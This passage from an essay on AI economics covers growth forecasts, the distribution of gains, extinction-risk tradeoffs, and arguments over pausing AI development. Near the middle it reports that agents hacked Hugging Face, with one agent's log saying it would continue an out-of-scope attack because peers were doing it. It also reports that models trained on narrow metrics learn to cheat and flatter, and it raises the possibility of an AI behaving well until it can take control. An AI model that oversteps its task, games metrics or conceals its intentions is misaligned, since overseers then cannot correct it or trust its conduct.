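Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth would require several things to be true together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI would have to speed up research dramatically. Consumers would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting their money to land, personal care and other things that stay scarce. Someone would have to be able to buy all the output, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage. This list is demanding, but it gives more support to the claim that explosive growth is unlikely than to the specific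 figure of 4–5%, which they say is not a forecast.

Moll has also bet on this with the philosopher William MacAskill. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays MacAskill $40,000 if American GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll would also win if growth peaked at 12%, so the bet doesn't test everything that he and Imas claim.

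### Who receives the gains

Weak links affect who receives the gains as well as how large they are, because whatever stays scarce earns high returns. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, if people remain essential for even a few tasks, machine output eventually becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls towards zero and workers receive almost everything. If machines can do every task, labour's share falls to zero instead.

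Jones sees the same pattern within jobs. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of what they do, so faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Drivers are in a weaker position because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the outcome also depends on politics. In their account, higher productivity raises wages only if technology creates new work for people and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Gans praises the book in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* for examining how power operates, which economists rarely do.

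The British cotton industry is one of Acemoglu and Johnson's main examples. In the late 18th century, manufacturers began to spin yarn by machine, which made it cheap and plentiful. People still wove cloth by hand, so there was much more work for weavers and their pay rose. Then manufacturers automated weaving too, and no new kind of work replaced it. Real wages fell by half and took a generation to recover, according to an account of their research in Chao News's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026). Weavers could do little about it, because the law banned unions from 1799 to 1824 and few workers could vote. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, had expected machinery to benefit everyone, but he changed his mind in 1821.

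The new looms can't have caused the whole fall. Weavers' pay was already dropping when power looms were still rare, partly because so many people had crowded into the trade. That fits the argument about bargaining power better than the one about automation.

This history is hard to turn into policy, because nobody can tell in advance which inventions will create work. Spinning machines put hand spinners out of work but made weavers prosperous. An official who wanted to favour machines that complement people might well have banned spinning machines. Writing from the left, Alberto Garzón complains in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) that Acemoglu's proposals for steering technology are too vague.

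His July 2026 essay is more specific. He wants governments to tax labour and capital at the same rate, subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and build markets for high-quality data. For example, he would like tools that help teachers predict which pupils will struggle instead of tools that replace teachers. Equal tax rates are the easiest of these proposals to defend because they require no forecast about any invention. They would only stop the tax system from rewarding firms for replacing workers with machines.

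Without such changes, Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He does not expect it to increase inequality between workers as much as earlier automation did, because AI's effects are spread more evenly across groups.

### Harms may come first

Jones and Tonetti presented their model at Princeton in February 2026. Balsinde (2026), summarising the talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, writes that weak links may delay explosive growth by about 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality and existential risk. This delay is reassuring only if the danger is delayed too. Jones has argued that weak links may even bring the danger forward, because when production needs every link, breaking one can do enormous damage. For example, a hospital needs power, staff, drugs and working computers, and an attacker has to disable only one of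 these.

In a mild example from October 2026, AI brought disruption before any clear gain in productivity. Researchers used it to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline while their operators rushed to protect them. Krugman (2026), in *Hack Apocalypse Now*, took this as a sign that AI might make the internet unusable within months. That seems too gloomy, since the same discovery let developers fix flaws that had been there for years.

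Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames such dangers on "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. Companies train their models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval or the number of tasks completed, and the models learn to cheat and flatter. He suspects that each new round of training also distorts a model's behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure.

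Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its log that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu recommends measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined areas such as legal work.

The economist Joshua Gans answered Acemoglu on Twitter and collected their posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Gans says that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, so the choice between the two is a false one. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about that combination, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a powerful machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. Gans is right. Acemoglu's diagnosis may explain recent incidents, but it is no reason to think that a more capable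 model with the same faults would be safe.

Gans also objects to the remedy of confining AI to safe areas, because it would leave experiments to a few companies and most people would never have come to use AI. He prefers to deal with problems as they appear, since people have learned to live with one another's distortions. That approach works for harms that a society can survive and correct, but not for extinction.

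### What each forecast implies about acceptable risk

Jones's simple model, in which AI is worth using only if the yearly risk of extinction is below the extra growth divided by 6, can be used to compare these forecasts. None of these economists makes the following calculation, which is this report's own.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 points | 0.01% |
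| Jones and Tonetti, slow version to 2040 | 0.2 points | 0.03% |
| European Central Bank's vice-president | up to 0.4 points | 0.07% |
| Moll and Imas (4–5%, less the usual 2%) | 2–3 points | 0.3–0.5% |
| Jones's example | 10 points | 1.7% |

At Acemoglu's rate, a risk of 1 in 9,000 a year would be enough to outweigh AI's benefits. The calculation treats productivity gains as income gains and leaves out improvements in health, which would raise every figure in the right-hand column. It also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. Someone whose income doesn't rise has no gain to offset the risk, so their acceptable risk is zero.

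Acemoglu's 0.66% in the top row applies to software that cuts costs on about a twentieth of the economy's tasks. The AI that Jones fears would be much more capable and would probably do far more for growth, so it would be misleading to weigh Acemoglu's gains against Jones's dangers.

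## Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead or waiting?

A government would need an estimate of the chance of extinction to use Jones's cutoffs. Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can make a good one, but he still favours going ahead. He gave his reasons in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

### Cowen's argument

1. Nobody who saw the arrival of printing or fossil fuels knew what they would lead to, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either.
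2. Every specific story about AI's future is therefore unlikely, including the story in which everyone dies.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, so people who argue about the distant future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.
4. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change. That period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI.
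5. If the United States waited, China would shape the technology instead, and Cowen sees no chance of an international agreement.
6. So Americans should "take the plunge", while researchers keep working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Cowen expects a lot of disruption. He would still choose to have the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He has funded some alignment research through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that people can't choose to stay where they are, so they should ask what they will get in return for the upheaval.

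### Does not knowing make extinction unlikely?

Scott Alexander gave the best-known reply in his Astral Codex Ten blog post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to think the ship was harmless.

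On Alexander's more charitable reading, Cowen may mean that the risk from a new invention is close to zero because people have survived every major one so far. But AI could also be compared with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Alexander counts about a dozen such arrivals among human ancestors and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which would put the risk close to 100%. This account of human evolution is crude, but it shows that the risk estimate depends heavily on the comparison chosen.

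Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can lower that figure by dividing the other outcomes more finely, which doesn't make extinction any less likely.

Alexander's rule has a similar problem. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all be 50% likely. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't imply a high probability or a low one. Alexander's estimate of 33% is a judgement he reached after thinking about the subject for a long time.

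So Cowen can't infer a low risk from ignorance, but other parts of his case still hold. People probably find doom easier to describe than adaptation, which is a reason to lower estimates like Alexander's, though nobody knows by how much. Cowen is also right that a world without advanced AI would still change and face dangers. These include wars and pandemics, and AI might help with both.

The argument about China also still stands, because it doesn't depend on uncertainty. If China would build an equally dangerous AI a year later, an American pause would gain a year at most. Whether an agreement is possible is a factual question, and the American side of it has changed since 2023. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees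 that the race is dangerous but doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning. Three American executives can't speak for China, but a slowdown no longer looks as unlikely as it did when Cowen wrote.

Cowen has himself treated ignorance as a reason to worry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he said that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried" about genetic engineering. He reasoned that if civilisation is on an acceptable course, an event that may matter more than nuclear weapons should worry us more than it cheers us. He reached the opposite conclusion about AI, most likely because by 2023 he no longer expected the acceptable course to continue. If so, that conclusion rests more on his belief that stability is ending than on his uncertainty.

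### How much growth Cowen expects

Cowen is less agnostic about the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. He is optimistic about the technology itself but expects people and institutions to hold it back.

Much of the American economy consists of government and industries that depend on government money, and Cowen expects these to adopt AI slowly. He argues that other industries will run into weak links. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve them. In teams of people and AIs, the weak link will often be the people, so a cleverer AI will add little. He also cites the slow spread of electricity and the steadiness of American growth.

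The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replies that an economy needs much besides labour. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he argues that limits such as energy, data and regulation will matter more as AI improves.

He held to the same figure in a May 2026 keynote, predicting that growth would rise from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He also called AI "plan A" for avoiding a crisis over public debt. In an interview with Sana Labs, he based the half-point increase on the late 1990s, when ordinary software and better inventory management raised productivity growth by about that much. He agrees that AI is far better than 1990s software, but thinks the limit is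 how fast people adopt it.

Cowen expects AI to add much more growth than Acemoglu does, but half a percentage point a year is still a small gain to set against extinction. Under Jones's rule of dividing the extra growth by six, it would justify a yearly extinction risk of only about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", but that doesn't show that the risk is this low. Slow adoption doesn't make it low either, because a terrorist could use AI to design a virus without approval from a regulator or a university.

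### Growth and survival in *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen would say that half a point of growth matters far more than it seems, because it compounds. In his 2018 book, *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. He told Wiblin that if growth had been a percentage point lower for the past thousand years, everyone would now live in extreme poverty.

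He also thinks wellbeing should not be discounted at all. At a rate of 5% or 7%, he says, a nickel today can be worth more than saving the whole world hundreds of years from now, which he finds absurd.

Refusing to discount the future makes growth more valuable, but it also makes extinction much worse. Suppose that civilisation will last another thousand years and that AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 2.5%. With Jones's utility function and gamma at 2, the faster growth adds only about 10 units of wellbeing in total, because people soon approach the ceiling of 7 a year either way. Immediate extinction would eliminate almost 7,000 units. The extra growth would therefore justify a one-time extinction risk of no more than 0.14%, or about 1 in 700.

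With log utility, the same calculation gives 13.5%. But log utility implies that life would be about five times as good by the end of the thousand years, and Cowen doubts that such a large improvement is possible. He told Wiblin that people could make life "twice as good and quite a bit longer", which fits better with a ceiling on how good life can get and so supports the lower cutoff.

Cowen also considers survival. In a passage that Wiblin read aloud, Cowen describes the way ahead as a "tightrope act" between progress and stability, and calls the end of the world terrible even if it comes in the very distant future. Earlier drafts discussed existential risk at much greater length, but he cut that material because other books had covered the subject. He says he never repudiated it.

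He argues that growth and survival usually go together, because a rich country can defend itself and pay for the science needed to stop an asteroid, while a stagnant United States would leave other free countries exposed. This could make his position defensible. In the example above, a 0.2% extinction risk from AI would be worth taking if the extra growth lowered other extinction risks by 0.1 percentage points. But national defence and asteroid science make people safer without adding much danger of their own, whereas the danger from AI may come from the same systems that produce the growth.

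### Should people who fear doom bet on it?

Cowen has also asked people who fear an AI catastrophe why they don't invest accordingly. The writer Tom Chivers replied that he expects AI to enrich the economy, with some chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answers that such people should keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money puts", which are rights to sell shares at a fixed price below today's. If a share index stands at 100, a put at 70 pays nothing unless the index falls below 70, and pays 20 if it falls to 50. Cowen thinks most routes to disaster would include a period of alarm in which these puts paid off, so people who don't buy them may not really believe their own warnings.

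In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI mostly advise him to invest, for example in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might then kill everyone. Only the first belief much affects what to buy, and AI optimists share it. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

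Most people who fear extinction from AI have little reason to buy puts, though Cowen is right that owning Nvidia shares doesn't show that someone has this fear. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next 20 years, and that half of the ways it could happen would crash the market first. This adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of a crash in a given year. American shares have fallen by 30% or more about once a decade since the 1970s, and sellers of puts already charge for that risk, so the fear of AI barely changes what a put is worth.

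The test is fairer to someone who sees a 50% chance of doom within five years. On the same assumptions, the added chance of a crash is about 5% a year, and put options might well look cheap. If that person still refused to buy them, we would learn something about their confidence but very little about AI.

### What interest rates can show

Share prices are hard to interpret because fast growth raises profits but may also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. A standard formula puts this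 together:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + gamma × growth in consumption

With impatience at 1% a year, it gives these rates:

| What people expect | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 2.5% growth, no extinction risk | 3.5% | 6% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 6% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |

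Actual rates have long been lower than this formula implies, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the levels. If investors expected 10% growth to start soon, long-term rates should be far higher than they are. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't expect growth to explode soon. Cowen similarly wrote in 2025 that market prices didn't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation.

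We can learn much less about extinction risk from interest rates. With gamma at 2, Cowen's extra half-point of growth and a 1% yearly risk that everyone dies have the same effect on the rate. Government borrowing or a boom in data-centre construction could also move rates by a percentage point. A yearly risk of 0.1%, enough to outweigh Cowen's half-point under Jones's rule, would be too small to distinguish from these other influences.

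Investors can also be wrong. Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can borrow cheaply now or bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Low rates reflect what investors believe, and investors have no more experience of superhuman AI than anyone else.

### When waiting is better

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that uncertainty favours caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes the industries that adopt it more productive, but it may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some industries can't go back to the old technology. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

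Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a gain of 1 a year for 20 years. Otherwise it causes a permanent loss of 100. The choice is to adopt it now or wait five years.

| | Adopt now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals whether it is dangerous | 8 | 13.5 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 8 | 3.5 |
| Waiting reveals the danger, but people can limit the loss to 10 | 17 | 13.5 |

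Adopting now is worth 8 on average, so it is better than never adopting. But waiting is better still if people learn in the meantime whether the technology is dangerous, because they can then avoid the loss of 100. If they would learn nothing by waiting, or if they could undo most of the damage, they should adopt now.

Cowen and Acemoglu therefore disagree about whether the uncertainty will shrink. If Cowen is right that nobody can foresee AI's effects, and a few more years won't change that, waiting only postpones the benefits. But if tests and limited use can reveal the danger, the uncertainty is a reason to wait.

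Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and a more productive technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because some uses are more dangerous than others.

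Their disasters leave survivors who can change course. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so people would have to learn beforehand from tests and smaller accidents. If an AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, these would give no warning, and years of safe use would be falsely reassuring.

### When going faster is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total chance of a catastrophe, even if it raises the danger at first.

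One reason faster progress could make people safer is that they would spend less time in each dangerous period. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Over 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. If faster progress shortens the stage to 25 years, the total falls to about 22%. That benefit would disappear if the speed-up also doubled the yearly risk to 2%.

The other reason is that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety, as in Jones's models. With good policy, the yearly risk rises at first and then falls as people spend more on protection. Faster growth brings that safer period sooner. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase the total risk if policy is bad enough or the acceleration itself is dangerous enough.

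The answer depends largely on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from introducing it. The risk of nuclear war continues every year, so it makes sense to hurry towards anything that would end it. But if each new generation of AI carries a one-time chance of disaster, developing it sooner brings the same risk forward without reducing it, and raises the risk if researchers need the extra time to make the AI safe. Houlden's pause has value because he assumes that the danger shrinks with each year of waiting.

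It also matters which technologies speed up. Aschenbrenner and Trammell consider progress in technology generally, including the technologies that protect people, but a race to build more capable AI could leave safety research further behind. Their argument that richer people buy more safety also holds only if governments spend the money, which they have barely begun to do for AI.

The two models can both be right about different parts of AI. Software that finds and repairs security flaws, or that speeds up vaccine development, shortens the time people spend exposed to existing dangers, which is a good reason to hurry it. An AI that could take over its own development would introduce a new danger. If tests could uncover that danger beforehand, delaying the AI to run them would be worthwhile.
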